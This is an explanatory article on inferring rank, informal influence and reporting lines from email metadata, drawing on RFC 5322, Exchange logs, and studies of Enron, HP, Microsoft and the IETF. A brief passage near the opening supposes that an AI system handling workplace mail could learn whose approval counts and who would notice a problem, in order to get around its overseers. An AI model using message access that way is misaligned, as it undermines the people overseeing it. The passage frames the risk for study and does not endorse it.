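# Inferring organizational structure and informal influence from email and communication metadata

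## What message records contain and what can be inferred from them

For more than twenty years, researchers have studied whether a system with access to an organization's messages could infer who is in charge, who has influence and how people reach decisions. Often they had only communication metadata, which records a message's sender, recipients, time, size and thread but not its text. An analyst can use this metadata to build an email network, a graph in which people are nodes and the messages between them are links, and then check whether a person's position in the graph matches their position in the organization.

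What can be inferred from message records matters for AI risk because AI systems now handle a good deal of workplace mail. According to *Need or Reputation?* (2026), assistants such as Gemini in Gmail and autonomous agents such as OpenClaw already draft and revise sensitive business messages. An AI system trying to get around its overseers would need to know things like whose approval counts and who would notice a problem, and it might learn them from the messages it handles.

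### The fields of a message record

Resnick (2008), in *RFC 5322*, the standard that defines the format of internet email, requires only a date and an author. The other fields are optional. These are the ones that matter for drawing a network:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | The time at which the author finished the message, for instance by pressing "send" |
| From | The author |
| Sender | The person who transmitted the message, if that was not the author |
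| To | The primary recipients |
| Cc | Other recipients, at whom the content may not be directed |
| Bcc | Recipients whose addresses the others do not see |
| Message-ID | A unique identifier for the message |
| In-Reply-To, References | The identifiers of earlier messages, which tie a reply to its thread |
| Subject | A short line on the topic |

Mail servers also keep their own logs. According to Microsoft's *Message tracking* documentation, logs on its Exchange mail server record the time, the sender, each recipient (with a To, Cc or Bcc label), the number of recipients and the total size with attachments. They also show when the server expanded a mailing list into its members. The logs leave out message content but keep the subject line unless an administrator turns that off, so a "metadata only" log may still reveal what a message was about.

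A server log covers everyone and includes blind copies, but it lacks the In-Reply-To and References fields that link replies to earlier messages, so an analyst has to guess at threads from subjects and times. A mailbox has the threads, but it covers one person and usually hides the blind copies on other people's messages. Permission to read one mailbox therefore shows roughly an ego network (that person's contacts and the ties to them), while seeing the full graph requires access to the whole organization's mail.

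The Sender field can mislead an analyst about who wrote a message. In Resnick's example, a secretary sends a message for someone else, so the secretary's address goes under Sender and the author's under From. Exchange logs the Sender address if there is one and the From address otherwise. If an assistant sends a director's mail this way, the log shows the assistant's address instead of the director's.

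### From a log to a network

The simplest method is to count the messages between each pair of people. Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, used one month of email at Microsoft to count how many messages each employee sent to every other employee. This produces a directed, weighted network, with a separate count for each direction between two people. *Long-term evolution of email networks* (2015) instead added the two counts, because they were usually similar in the organization it studied. This makes the network simpler but removes any sign of who writes without getting an answer.

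Mass mailings are a bigger problem. One announcement to 5,000 people creates 5,000 links, and probably none of them is a working relationship. At Microsoft, Josephs and colleagues found a few "super-senders" who wrote to tens of thousands of colleagues within the month, which they thought might reflect mailing lists. One remedy is to drop such messages outright: Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman, in *Email as Spectroscopy*, a study of HP's research laboratory, excluded anything sent to a list of more than 10 recipients. De Choudhury, Mason and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring Relevant Social Networks from Interpersonal Communication*, let the arithmetic do the work. They weighted each link by the geometric mean of the two directions,

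weight = √(messages from i to j × messages from j to i),

so that 16 messages one way and 4 the other give a weight of 8, while 400 one way and none back give 0.

But the reach of someone's mass mail is some evidence of their rank, because managers send announcements to everyone beneath them. Sims, Sinitsyn and Eidenbenz (2014), in *Hierarchical and Matrix Structures in a Large Organizational Email Network*, kept the announcements at Los Alamos National Laboratory for this reason and used them to model the hierarchy. They removed bounced messages and other automatic mail, but still had about 32,000 addresses, roughly three times the number of employees, because many people used more than one address and some addresses belonged to services like software support. An analyst therefore has to match addresses to people before treating the nodes of a network as individuals.

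Researchers also disagree about how to treat copied recipients. Tyler and colleagues used only the "To" and "From" fields. *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* (2017) treats "To" and "Cc" recipients alike. Belay's *Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails* (2024), a student reanalysis of the email that investigators released after the energy company Enron collapsed, also counts blind copies. I doubt that one approach is right for every purpose.

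 A copy to the boss is weak evidence that two people work closely together, yet it may be decent evidence of who supervises whom.

Researchers also choose a threshold, the minimum number of messages that counts as a link. Tyler and colleagues started with 878,765 emails logged at HP over about twelve weeks. They removed external mail and mail to large lists, which left 185,773 emails between 485 current employees. They linked two people only if the pair had exchanged at least 30 messages and each had sent the other at least 5. The resulting network had 367 people and 1,110 links, and excluded about a quarter of the employees. *Long-term evolution of email networks* used a threshold of only 12 messages a year, roughly a tenth of the HP rate.

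These choices change the results. When De Choudhury and colleagues raised their threshold from one message a year to five, the number of links fell about tenfold. They then tested which threshold best predicted facts such as a person's status or who would write to whom in future. Thresholds of 5 to 10 reciprocated emails a year worked best, improving accuracy by about 30% over naive choices. They concluded that there is no one "true" network, since different definitions of a tie suit different questions. Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, described the underlying problem in MIT Technology Review's *Can Social Networks Be Generated Automatically?* (2010): "You don't get to directly observe relationships, you get to observe communication events."

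A threshold can also suit one measure and distort another. *Valued Ties Tell Fewer Lies* (2011) examined messages among 32 researchers on an early electronic network. The threshold that best preserved closeness (how few steps separate a person from everyone else) kept about 3 to 3.5 links per person. The best threshold for betweenness, a measure of who sits on the routes between others, kept 8.5.

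### Rank, influence and decisions

Studies in this field often speak of finding "important" people, which can mean at least three things.

Formal rank is a person's place in the reporting tree, the hierarchy that links each employee to one supervisor, up to the chief executive. Inferences about rank are the easiest to check because organizations keep charts, which can serve as ground truth, an independent record to compare them with. An analyst might guess someone's level, or guess which employee is the superior in a dominance pair (two people in the same chain of command, one above the other). Reconstructing the whole tree is much harder because it requires identifying the right supervisor for every employee.

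Informal influence is the ability to change what colleagues do or decide, beyond the authority of one's formal position. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Six Myths About Informal Networks* observes that most executives, shown their own organization chart, will admit it only partly reflects how things get done. Some of this influence comes from dependence. *Echoes of power* (2011) distinguishes the power of a formal role from situational power, which one person has over another who needs something from them. While a server is down, the only engineer who can restart it has situational power over a vice president who needs it. Companies don't chart informal influence, so researchers have to ask employees about it or look for its effects on what people do.

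A decision path is the sequence of people who propose, shape, approve or block a decision. Metadata can show that an engineer wrote to a manager, that the manager then wrote to the director, and that a reply came back down an hour later, but not whether the director approved a plan, asked a question or acknowledged the news. It also misses whatever people settled in a meeting. Exchange logs approvals and rejections for moderated mail, but these only record whether a moderator allowed a message to be delivered.

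In *Written Dialog and Social Power*, Prabhakaran and Rambow (2013) separated hierarchical power, situational power, influence and control over the communication, and found that each affects written dialog differently. A method that works for rank may therefore fail for influence. A prompt in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) instructs a language model to describe an employee's decision-making power, response habits and regular contacts, all from their emails. The model could identify the contacts correctly and still misjudge the employee's power.

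### Measuring position: a six-person example

A centrality is a score for a person's position in a network. Three simple centralities come up often, and a small invented office shows how they work and how they go wrong.

Director D has an assistant, A, and two managers, M1 and M2. Engineer E1 reports to M1, and engineer E2 reports to M2. Over some period they exchange these messages, counting both directions together: A–D 40, A–M1 35, A–M2 30, D–M1 20, D–M2 15, M1–E1 50, M2–E2 45 and E1–E2 10.

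Degree is the number of people with whom someone exchanges messages. Message volume is the total number of messages they send and receive. Betweenness is the share of shortest paths between two other people that pass through the person, added up over every such pair. For instance, M1 and M2 never write to each other, and the two shortest paths between them run through A and D, so A and D each get half a point. M1 gets two points, because E1's shortest paths to A and to D both run through M1.

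| Person | Degree | Message volume | Betweenness | Betweenness with a 30-message threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director D | 3 | 75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Assistant A | 3 | 105 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Manager M1 | 3 | 105 | 2 | 4 |
| Manager M2 | 3 | 90 | 2 | 4 |
| Engineer E1 | 2 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Engineer E2 | 2 | 55 | 1 | 0 |

The director does not rank first in any of these columns. In betweenness, the director scores below even the engineers, who each get one point because they write to one another across the two teams.

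The assistant is the more serious problem because, apart from each other, the assistant (A) and the director (D) have exactly the same contacts. Swapping their names would leave the unweighted network unchanged, so any measure based only on who is linked to whom must give them the same score. Message counts wrongly rank the assistant, with 105, above the director, with 75.

Setting a threshold of 30 messages per link makes things worse, because it removes the director's links to both managers and leaves only the link to the assistant. The assistant is then at the center of the network, with three contacts and a betweenness of 8, while the director has a betweenness of 0. An outsider who read this network as an organization chart would conclude that the assistant was in charge.

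In the larger of two research groups that Sims and colleagues mapped at Los Alamos, administrative assistants, seminar organizers and several project leaders had betweenness similar to the managers'. In the smaller group, the two managers ranked highest, followed by a member of the technical support staff. Sims and colleagues also note that support staff send mail on behalf of managers. An assistant's high score is an error if the goal is to infer formal rank, but it may reflect real influence if the assistant controls access to a director.

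### Measuring accuracy

The same office can show how researchers score an inference. Its six people form 15 pairs, and 5 of them are true reporting links: D with each of A, M1 and M2, and each engineer with their manager. Suppose an analyst guesses that any pair with at least 30 messages is a reporting link.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The rule gets 11 of 15 pairs right, or 73%. Answering "no" for every pair would get 67% right but find none of the real links. The true-positive rate is the share of real links that the rule finds, which is 3 of 5, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-links that it wrongly flags, which is 2 of 10, or 20%. Both wrongly flagged pairs include the assistant. With a threshold of 15 messages, the rule would find all five real links and wrongly flag the same two pairs.

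A looser threshold for inferring relationships from email usually finds more of the real ones but also wrongly flags more pairs. Wuchty and Uzzi (2011), in *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps*, compared email in a professional services firm with the relationships that employees reported. The HP threshold found 83.6% of the reported relationships and wrongly flagged 22.9% of the other pairs. A looser threshold from other research found 97.3% but wrongly flagged 68.8%.

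AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real link scores higher than a randomly chosen non-link, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the six-person office, ranking pairs by message count gives a high AUC of 0.92, but 7 of the 10 non-links are pairs who never wrote to each other, so they are easy to rank below real links. The ranking's only errors are in the comparisons that determine whether the managers report to the director or to the assistant.

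Reporting links are harder to infer in large organizations because almost every pair of employees has none. A company of 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs and only 999 reporting links, so a program that never predicted a link would be 99.8% accurate. A program that found every real link but had a false-positive rate of 1% would also flag about 5,000 false ones, so only about one in six of its predicted links would be right.

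## The Enron archive: predicting rank from a company's released email

Much of the early research on inferring hierarchy from email used a single archive, the email of the energy company Enron. In February 2002, two months after Enron filed for bankruptcy, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) began investigating whether companies had manipulated electricity and gas prices in the western states during 2000 and 2001. It gathered more than 2 terabytes of records from at least 200 organizations. In its *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003), FERC decided to publish nearly all of these records, including many that companies had asked it to keep confidential, so that people could see the evidence behind its decisions. Hemminger (2005), in *The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2002 Investigation of Enron*, calls the release unusual and describes the result as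 the first large collection of real company data, including email, that was widely available for research.

The mail went online on March 26, 2003. Enron employees called the commission to complain that their personal information was on the internet, and on April 7 the commission took the emails down for review. According to FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004), staff reviewed 124,697 documents that companies or individuals wanted removed, cleared about three-quarters for release, and marked 29,085 for permanent removal. The removed material included social security numbers, home telephone numbers and employee performance evaluations. Evaluations are good evidence of who supervises whom, so the review probably removed some of the most direct evidence of Enron's hierarchy.

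### Whose mail the archive holds

Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 raw messages belonging to 158 users, then removed folders that software had apparently created. Other groups cleaned the data differently. EDRP's *Enron Email Datasets*, a guide to the versions, lists one with more than a million records, one with 517,431 and one with 200,399. The number of users also varies, from 149 to 161. Two studies of "the Enron email" may therefore have analyzed quite different networks.

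The Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* describes the users as mostly senior management, so they were not a random sample of the company. The archive consists of about 150 overlapping ego networks, each centered on one user's mailbox. Thousands of other people appear in it, but only through messages in these mailboxes. A message between two employees whose mailboxes investigators didn't collect is missing unless someone also sent it to one of the users.

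Matching mailboxes to people is also difficult. In *Inferring Formal Titles in Organizational Email Archives*, Namata found three addresses for one employee that an earlier, widely cited list had missed. One of them had received 176 messages from 71 senders. At least three folders held more than one person's mail, and in one case two men had used the same address for a time. Two other folders seemed to belong to the same executive. Researchers commonly used a spreadsheet of job titles that listed 40 of its 151 people only as "Employee" and 29 as "N/A".

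### The social score

Rowe, Creamer and colleagues (2007), in *Automated Social Hierarchy Detection through Email Network Analysis*, tried to rank employees without reading their messages. Their "social score" combines 11 measures in four steps:

1. Count each person's messages and measure how quickly others reply to them. The next message from the same contact counts as a reply if it arrives within three business days. The assumption is that people answer important colleagues faster.
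2. Link any two people who have exchanged at least a set number of messages, then find all the cliques, which are groups where everyone has a link to everyone else. A clique of n people is worth 2ⁿ⁻¹ points, so a clique of 5 is worth 16 points and a clique of 10 is worth 512. A second version of the clique score also takes response times into account.
3. Calculate standard network measures for each person, such as degree and betweenness.
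4. Rescale every measure so that the lowest value in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100, and take a weighted average.

Rowe and colleagues tried this on Enron's western power traders, a division of 54 email users, and compared the ranking with the division's organization chart. These are some of the results:

| Place | Position | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vice president, head of the division | 75.68 |
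| 2 | Senior administrative assistant | 63.51 |
| 3 | Administrative assistant | 62.84 |
| 4 | Staff | 61.67 |
| 5 | Specialist | 53.68 |
| 17 | Vice president | 32.51 |
| 24 | Vice president | 29.23 |
| 37 | Senior receptionist | 20.51 |
| 38 | Director | 20.33 |

The method found the head of the division, Tim Belden. It also ranked both of his assistants above the other two vice presidents, the same error that appeared in the invented six-person office. Missing data may explain some of the other mistakes. Rowe and colleagues had no response time for 21 of the 47 people in their results and gave each a response score of 0. Those 21 included the vice president ranked 24th and the director ranked 38th.

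They considered the top of the ranking very accurate. Where the lower ranks differed from the chart, they suggested that the ranking revealed the "true social hierarchy" of the division. That might be right, but if disagreement with the chart counts as a discovery rather than an error, no result could count against the method. Testing the claim would require independent evidence of influence, such as a survey of the traders.

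The weights are another problem. Rowe and colleagues let users change them and redraw the chart if it "misrepresented" the real hierarchy, but users can only judge that if they already know the hierarchy. They also ran the method on their own laboratory's email and found that it clearly separated the professor, the students and outsiders, but they knew the answer in advance there too. Some of the same researchers later set the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of measures along which people differ most. Creamer, Stolfo and colleagues describe this version in *Discovering Organizational Hierarchy through a Corporate Ranking Algorithm*. It removes the hand-tuning, but the differences it finds aren't necessarily differences in rank.

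### Importance as entropy

Shetty and Adibi (2005), in *Discovering important nodes through graph entropy*, took a different approach. Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. If p is the share of all messages that travel along a given link, then the entropy of the network is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the links. It is high when many links carry similar amounts of mail and low when a few links carry most of it. One can then score a person's importance by removing them from the network and seeing how much the entropy changes.

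In the six-person office, for example, the eight links have an entropy of 2.85 bits. Removing the assistant lowers this by 0.77 bits, more than removing anyone else. Removing either manager lowers it by about 0.7 bits, and removing the director lowers it by only 0.67. So in this example entropy wrongly ranks the assistant above the director, as message volume does.

Shetty and Adibi's model is more elaborate and borrows statistical techniques from text mining. They aimed to find "interesting" and influential members of an organization, which is harder to check than rank because an organization chart doesn't show who is interesting. In Belay's reanalysis, which employees looked most important depended on the centrality measure and the threshold.

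### Guessing job titles

Namata tested his predictions more strictly. He found job titles for 124 of the mailbox owners using court documents, web searches, an internal phone list and the emails, and sorted these people into six groups: 11 corporate officers, 24 vice presidents, 32 directors, 28 managers, 17 specialists and 12 associates. He then trained standard classification programs to guess a person's group from message counts alone.

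The main input was the number of messages each person had exchanged with each of the other mailbox owners. The best program built many decision trees from random samples of the data and combined their predictions by vote. Namata tested it by leaving out one person at a time, training it on the other 123 and using it to predict that person's title. It was right 53.2% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing.

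Adding more information raised the accuracy to 62%. This information included how many messages each person exchanged with people of each title, according to Namata, Getoor and Diehl's *Inferring Organizational Titles in Online Communication*, a shorter account of the same work. The higher figure therefore assumes the analyst already knows everyone else's titles. This is realistic for filling a gap in a staff directory, but an outsider with only a message log would have no titles to start from.

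The amount of mail people sent and received predicted their title much less accurately than whom they wrote to. Using only those message counts, the program was right 25.8% of the time, the same as if it had guessed "director" for everyone.

Accuracy also varied a lot by title. The best version identified 79% of the vice presidents, 75% of the associates and 73% of the corporate officers, but only 32% of the managers. Most errors put people close to their true level, such as classifying a director as a vice president. Some may not have been errors, because two of the "managers" the program often misclassified were actually managing directors, a much more senior position at Enron. Namata also gave each person a single title, although people were promoted during the years the archive covers.

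He repeated the test on people outside the core group, using a phone list of about 4,000 employees in Enron's wholesale business. Only 416 of them, about a tenth, could be included, because the test required at least 50 emails exchanged with the mailbox owners and one of the five most common titles. The best program was right 55% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the method still worked for these employees even though most of their mail was missing.

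### Who is the boss?

The largest test on the archive came from Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy*. They used organization charts attached to Enron emails to build a hierarchy of 1,518 employees, with 13,724 dominance pairs. A pair could be an analyst and a supervisor, or the same analyst and the chief executive.

Their method for guessing the superior in each pair was about as simple as possible: choose the person with more contacts. It was right for 83.88% of the pairs. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the two people were among the mailbox owners:

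| Pairs | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All 13,724 pairs | 83.88% |
| Both people own mailboxes in the archive | 79.31% |
| One owns a mailbox, the other does not | 93.75% |
| Neither owns a mailbox | 74.57% |

These are strong results for a rule with no training and no access to the text. They are also easy to overstate.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the rule only on pairs in which one person ranked above the other, so it only had to guess the direction, and a coin toss would have been right half the time. These dominance pairs make up 1.2% of the about 1.15 million possible pairs among 1,518 employees. The rule cannot pick them out, because it would name one person as the boss in any pair, even a trader in Portland and a lawyer in Houston who had never heard of each other.

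A method can correctly predict which person in a pair ranks higher without identifying anyone's supervisor. If each employee has one direct supervisor, at most about 1,500 of the 13,724 pairs are direct reporting links. The rest join people two or more levels apart. Many of these are presumably easier to predict, since a vice president and a junior analyst are likely to have very different numbers of contacts. A method could do well on these pairs without being able to tell which of three managers the analyst works for.

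The selection of mailboxes inflates the 93.75% figure for mixed pairs. Suppose two employees each write to 60 people, 10 of whom own mailboxes in the archive. If only the first employee also owns a mailbox, all 60 of that employee's contacts are visible, while the second may show only the 10 mailbox owners and anyone else on the same messages. The first employee therefore appears to have far more contacts and, because investigators mostly collected senior people's mail, is also usually the boss. Guessing that the person whose mailbox FERC released is the superior would probably get many of these pairs right without using the network.

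Without the mixed pairs, the accuracy must lie between 74.57% and 79.31%. The upper figure, for pairs of mailbox owners, is the fairest test of the rule because both people's contacts are visible, but it covers only a selected group. The lower figure is for pairs in which neither person owns a mailbox. Their visible contacts are largely with mailbox owners, most of whom are senior, so the rule may work here because higher-ranking people deal with a larger number of senior colleagues. A count of all contacts in a complete log might perform differently.

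### Comparison with reading the text

Agarwal and colleagues also compared their contact rule with a program that analyzed message text using a list of phrases Gilbert (2012) had linked to workplace hierarchy. For pairs who had written to each other, the text program was right 82.37% of the time and the contact rule 87.58%.

They calculated that methods of this type could reach at most 59.61% accuracy over all 13,724 pairs, because such a method has to guess when two people never wrote to each other. That ceiling assumes the method gets every pair with messages right and guesses correctly on half of the others. This implies that only about 19% of the pairs had exchanged any messages in the archive.

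The ceiling is low because messages are missing, so it is a poor measure of how informative the text is. It applies only to programs that analyze just the messages between two people. A program that used the whole archive could find evidence about a pair in a third person's email, in signatures or in an announcement of a promotion.

The contact rule's 5-point lead on pairs who wrote to each other may also partly reflect how the archive was collected. A message between two people is usually in the archive only if at least one of them had a collected mailbox. The comparison is therefore skewed toward pairs for which the collection process helps the contact rule but not the phrase program. On an archive that covered everyone equally, the gap might shrink or reverse.

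Agarwal and colleagues got their ground truth, the organization charts, from the email itself. The standard research copy leaves out attachments, but a reader with permission to open the original messages and their attachments could have looked at the same charts without inferring anything from contact counts. Inference from metadata matters most where the reader can't open messages, where no one has mailed a chart, or where the chart is out of date.

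### A company in collapse

Enron was also an unusual company to learn from, and its communication changed as it failed. Diesner, Frantz and Carley (2005) compared the email network before and during the crisis and found that employees began writing to a wider range of people, including new contacts. They paid less attention to formal roles, and their messages bypassed the chain of command.

Discover's *Enron E-Mails May Reveal Pre-Crisis Patterns at Large Companies* reports that Ben Collingsworth and Ronaldo Menezes, of the Florida Institute of Technology, counted about 100 active email cliques at first and almost 800 around a month before the collapse. This increase is a problem for the social score, which gives people credit for every clique they belong to and doubles a clique's value with each extra member. An employee whose job hadn't changed could get a very different score depending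 on which months the analyst used.

Using Agarwal and colleagues' data, Bregolin (2025) found that information at Enron mostly flowed upward and that superiors received more precise information than subordinates did. He takes this as a sign that superiors kept the right to make decisions. Right after Jeff Skilling resigned as chief executive in August 2001, however, subordinates received more and better information than before.

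All this could bias the accuracy figures in either direction. If people in a crisis write across the chain of command, their messages should reveal less about rank, and the same methods might do better in a stable company. But a crisis may also bring senior people many new contacts, which would make the "more contacts" rule look more accurate than it normally is. Settling the question requires complete logs from companies that aren't failing, such as the month of Microsoft email that Josephs and colleagues studied.

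Some Enron employees also had reasons to hide what they were doing. *The network structures of corrupt innovations*, a thesis that used Enron email from 1998 to 2002, found that communication was far less reciprocal in networks that shared covert information than in those that shared information openly. If covert ties elsewhere follow the same pattern, discarding one-way traffic when cleaning the data, as Tyler and colleagues did at HP, would tend to remove the relationships people most wanted to hide.

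## Company-wide email logs checked against real organization charts

A log that covers a whole company avoids the worst problem with the Enron archive, which is that people can look well connected just because investigators collected their mailboxes. If the company also provides its organization chart, researchers can check an inference about any employee against it.

### Finding working groups at HP

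Tyler and colleagues wanted to find the groups people at HP's research laboratory actually worked in, and to see whether the email network also showed who led those groups.

Their program looks for links that connect otherwise separate groups. A link's betweenness is the number of shortest paths between people that run along it. If two departments have only one link between them, every path from one to the other uses it, so its betweenness is high. The program removes the link with the highest betweenness, recalculates betweenness for the remaining links and repeats, and the network gradually breaks into pieces.

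The method also needs a rule for when to stop splitting the network. Tyler and colleagues counted any piece with five or fewer people as one community, because the smallest structure they thought worth splitting was two triangles joined by a link, which has six people. They counted a larger piece of N people as one community once no link in it had a betweenness above N − 1, which is the betweenness of a link to someone with only one contact.

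The order in which the program removes links can change the communities it finds. With HP's 30-message threshold, the six-person office has five links, and the assistant's links to the two managers tie for the highest betweenness, at 8. This is above the cutoff of 5, so the program must remove one of them. If it cuts the link to M1, then M1 and E1 form one community and everyone else forms another. If it cuts the link to M2, the director and the assistant end up with M1's team instead. Tyler and colleagues therefore ran the program 50 times, with some randomness, and recorded how often each person landed in each community. In the six-person office, the director and the assistant would each belong to both teams about half the time, which roughly matches their jobs.

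At HP the program found 66 communities with an average of 8.4 people. According to the company directory, 49 fell entirely within one lab or unit and 17 included people from more than one. Tyler and colleagues then interviewed 16 people from seven communities. All 16 said that their community reflected reality: 11 recognized their department, four a project group and one a discussion group. Seven said someone was missing, and six said one person didn't belong. One community included three people from different labs who were working together on a printer circuit board, which an organization chart would not have shown. The engineer among them said, "I'm completely out of this group, organization-wise."

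The interviews were a lenient test, though, because people saw the proposed group before saying whether it made sense. It would have been stricter to have each person list their colleagues first and then compare that list with the program's group. The interviewees, not the program, identified a manager or coordinator in each of the seven communities.

For evidence about leadership, Tyler and colleagues drew the network with a standard layout method, in which people repel each other and links pull them together like springs. They then compared each person's distance from the center of the drawing with the number of levels between that person and the lab director:

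| Distance from center | Average levels below the lab director | People |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 2.05 | 23 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 3.43 | 71 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 3.88 | 91 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 4.01 | 83 |
| Over 0.4 | 3.66 | 51 |

The 23 people at the center were clearly more senior than the rest. Differences among the others were small, and the people at the outer edge were on average slightly more senior than those in the next two rings. The drawing could therefore help someone guess who was near the top of the laboratory, but it would be little help in telling a middle manager from a researcher.

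### Who writes to whom at Microsoft

Josephs and colleagues used a much larger email log from Microsoft, whose records for May 2019 contained 241,718 employee identifiers, 95.5 million emails and a complete chart of everyone's supervisor. About 89% of the identifiers appeared in both the email data and the chart, and the final network had about 197,000 people.

Josephs and colleagues divided the company into 88 teams, each made up of everyone below a leader two steps from the chief executive. The teams were large, with an average of 2,237 members and a maximum of 19,458. On average, 9.1% of all possible pairs within a team exchanged at least one email during the month, compared with 0.2% of possible pairs between two different teams.

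At Microsoft, two people who email each other are usually on different teams. Each employee has far more colleagues outside the team than inside it, so even a very low rate of contact with outsiders produces many links between teams. Josephs and colleagues calculated an index that compares links between teams with links inside them, and its value for the whole company implies that about three-quarters of links crossed a team boundary. The number of messages two people exchange is better evidence that they share a team than the existence of a link. All but one of the 88 teams had more external links than internal ones, but 21 of them exchanged more messages internally.

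Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman (2013), in *Discretion Within Constraint*, measured what else two people who email each other tend to have in common. They obtained three months of mail, plus an earlier month for background, from 30,328 US employees of a large technology company that they call BigCo. They removed messages with more than four recipients and direct exchanges with administrative assistants, then estimated how much more often two people wrote to each other if they shared a given characteristic and were otherwise similar:

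| What the two people share | Email rate compared with similar pairs who do not |
|---|---|
| Business unit | 6.18 times |
| Office, compared with offices 100 miles apart | 5.53 times |
| Job function, such as sales or finance | 2.13 times |
| Job function and a narrower specialty within it | 6.84 times |
| Salary band | 1.43 times |

Email at BigCo was therefore much better evidence of where people worked and what they worked on than of their grade. Even so, 41% of the pairs who emailed each other were in different business units.

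Kleinbaum and colleagues also used the mass mail that most researchers discard. Two people who receive the same group messages may belong to the same committee, project or reporting line. Pairs of employees who had received three of the same group messages in September exchanged 14% more direct mail over the next three months than similar pairs who had received none in common. The effect is small, but an outsider could use it to look for groups that appear on no chart.

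### Rank and the number of contacts

The contact rule that got 83.88% of Enron's dominance pairs right relies on senior people having more contacts. Senior people at Microsoft did have more contacts on average. Josephs and colleagues fitted a line that falls from about 506 contacts at the top of the hierarchy to about 131 at the bottom of a team, counting a contact twice if mail went both ways. Senior people also tended to score higher on betweenness and three other centrality measures.

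Rank can be much harder to infer than averages like these suggest. Assuming an ordinary regression on all 197,000 people, the published slope and its margin of error imply that an employee's relative position explained only about 2% of the variation in number of contacts. A few "super-senders" account for some of that variation, so a measure less sensitive to extreme values would probably be better for inferring rank.

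Horta Ribeiro, Shapiro and Suri (2025), in *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks*, used such a measure on seven months of Microsoft's communication from 2022 and 2023. They scored each employee with PageRank, which gives people credit for having contacts who are themselves central. They then compared the order of the scores with the order of people in the hierarchy, separately for email, instant messages and Engage, the company's internal social network:

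| | Correlation with levels below the chief executive | Correlation with number of subordinates | Share of the 5% most central who manage nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | −0.21 | 0.27 | 72% |
| Instant messages | −0.14 | 0.25 | 63% |
| Internal social network | −0.02 | 0.01 | 83% |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The figures in the first column are negative because senior people are fewer levels below the chief executive. The email correlation of −0.21 is real but weak. If both measures followed a bell curve, the email measure would put two randomly chosen employees in the right order about 57% of the time. Enron's dominance pairs were easier to order because many were several levels apart.

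The last column shows that someone who assumed the most central people in the email network were managers would be wrong 72% of the time. That could still be lower than the share of non-managers among all employees, since most people in any large company manage nobody. On the internal social network, centrality was no guide to rank.

Inferring seniority from the number of contacts would also tend to overestimate women's rank relative to men's at BigCo. The average woman there had 46.4 contacts and the average man 38.2, but the share of women fell as rank rose. Glenbrook's *Coordination and Communication in Modern, Complex, Multiunit Firms* summarizes an earlier working paper by the same researchers, which found that women, mid- to high-level executives, and people in executive management, sales and marketing were the most likely to communicate across groups. People who connect groups score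 higher on betweenness, so a high score may indicate a salesperson with contacts in many groups as readily as an executive.

Michalski, Palus and Kazienko (2011) ranked employees at a Polish manufacturing firm using standard centrality measures. Nurek and Michalski (2020) later found that adding data such as each person's days of overtime improved guesses about job titles there. An analyst with only a message log could roughly estimate overtime from when people sent mail.

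### Who answers whom

Another possible sign of rank is how often a person's emails are reciprocated. Josephs and colleagues calculated two percentages for each Microsoft employee. The first was the share of people the employee wrote to who also wrote to the employee, and the second was the share of people who wrote to the employee that the employee also wrote to. The first was usually higher for senior employees, which Josephs and colleagues describe as high-ranking people getting their emails reciprocated more often than they reciprocate.

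This gap could arise because managers hear from more people than they write to, rather than because subordinates hurry to answer the boss. Both percentages have the same numerator, the number of people with whom the employee exchanged mail in both directions. If a director writes to 50 people and hears from 100, and 40 people are on both lists, the first percentage is 80% and the second is 40%. The data were also monthly totals, so nobody could tell whether a particular message was a reply.

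The result does show that mail from many different people converges on senior employees. Barnes, Karan and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy*, found something similar at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer organization that writes technical standards for the internet. The IETF does most of its work on public mailing lists, and its archive covers 989,911 interactions among 23,741 participants since 1980. Records of who held which role were complete only from 2012, so the analysis of hierarchy used 557,236 interactions among 10,319 people.

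Barnes and colleagues compared regular participants, the chairs of working groups, and the area directors who oversee several groups. More replies went up this hierarchy than down it, especially between regular participants and chairs. Replies between chairs and directors went down the hierarchy about as often as up, though the balance kept shifting.

Starting a discussion was a stronger sign of rank. Chairs were 6–10% of active participants but started 30–50% of the threads. Directors were about 0.5% of participants and started 5–10%. This probably also explains part of the upward flow, because people who start threads get the replies.

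In the IETF records, people sent an average of 219 emails to the lists in the year before they first became directors and 209 in the year after. New chairs went from 67 to 77, a small change given how widely individuals varied. The people who became leaders were already unusually active, so a method based on activity might identify a future director a year before the appointment. That result would count as an error when checked against the organization chart from that time.

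But the IETF is an unusual hierarchy because its participants are volunteers, and a chair is not their boss in the way a Microsoft manager is. The archive also omits private mail, where some of the real negotiation may take place.

### Rebuilding the reporting tree

The work above concerns rank or group membership. Josephs and colleagues also tested several ways to reconstruct the whole reporting tree from email, each based on an assumption about who writes to whom.

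The maximum spanning tree method is based on the assumption that people exchange the most mail with their supervisor and direct reports. A spanning tree connects everyone without any loops, and the maximum spanning tree is the one whose links carry the most messages in total. One way to build it is to start with the busiest link and keep adding the next busiest, skipping any link that would close a loop.

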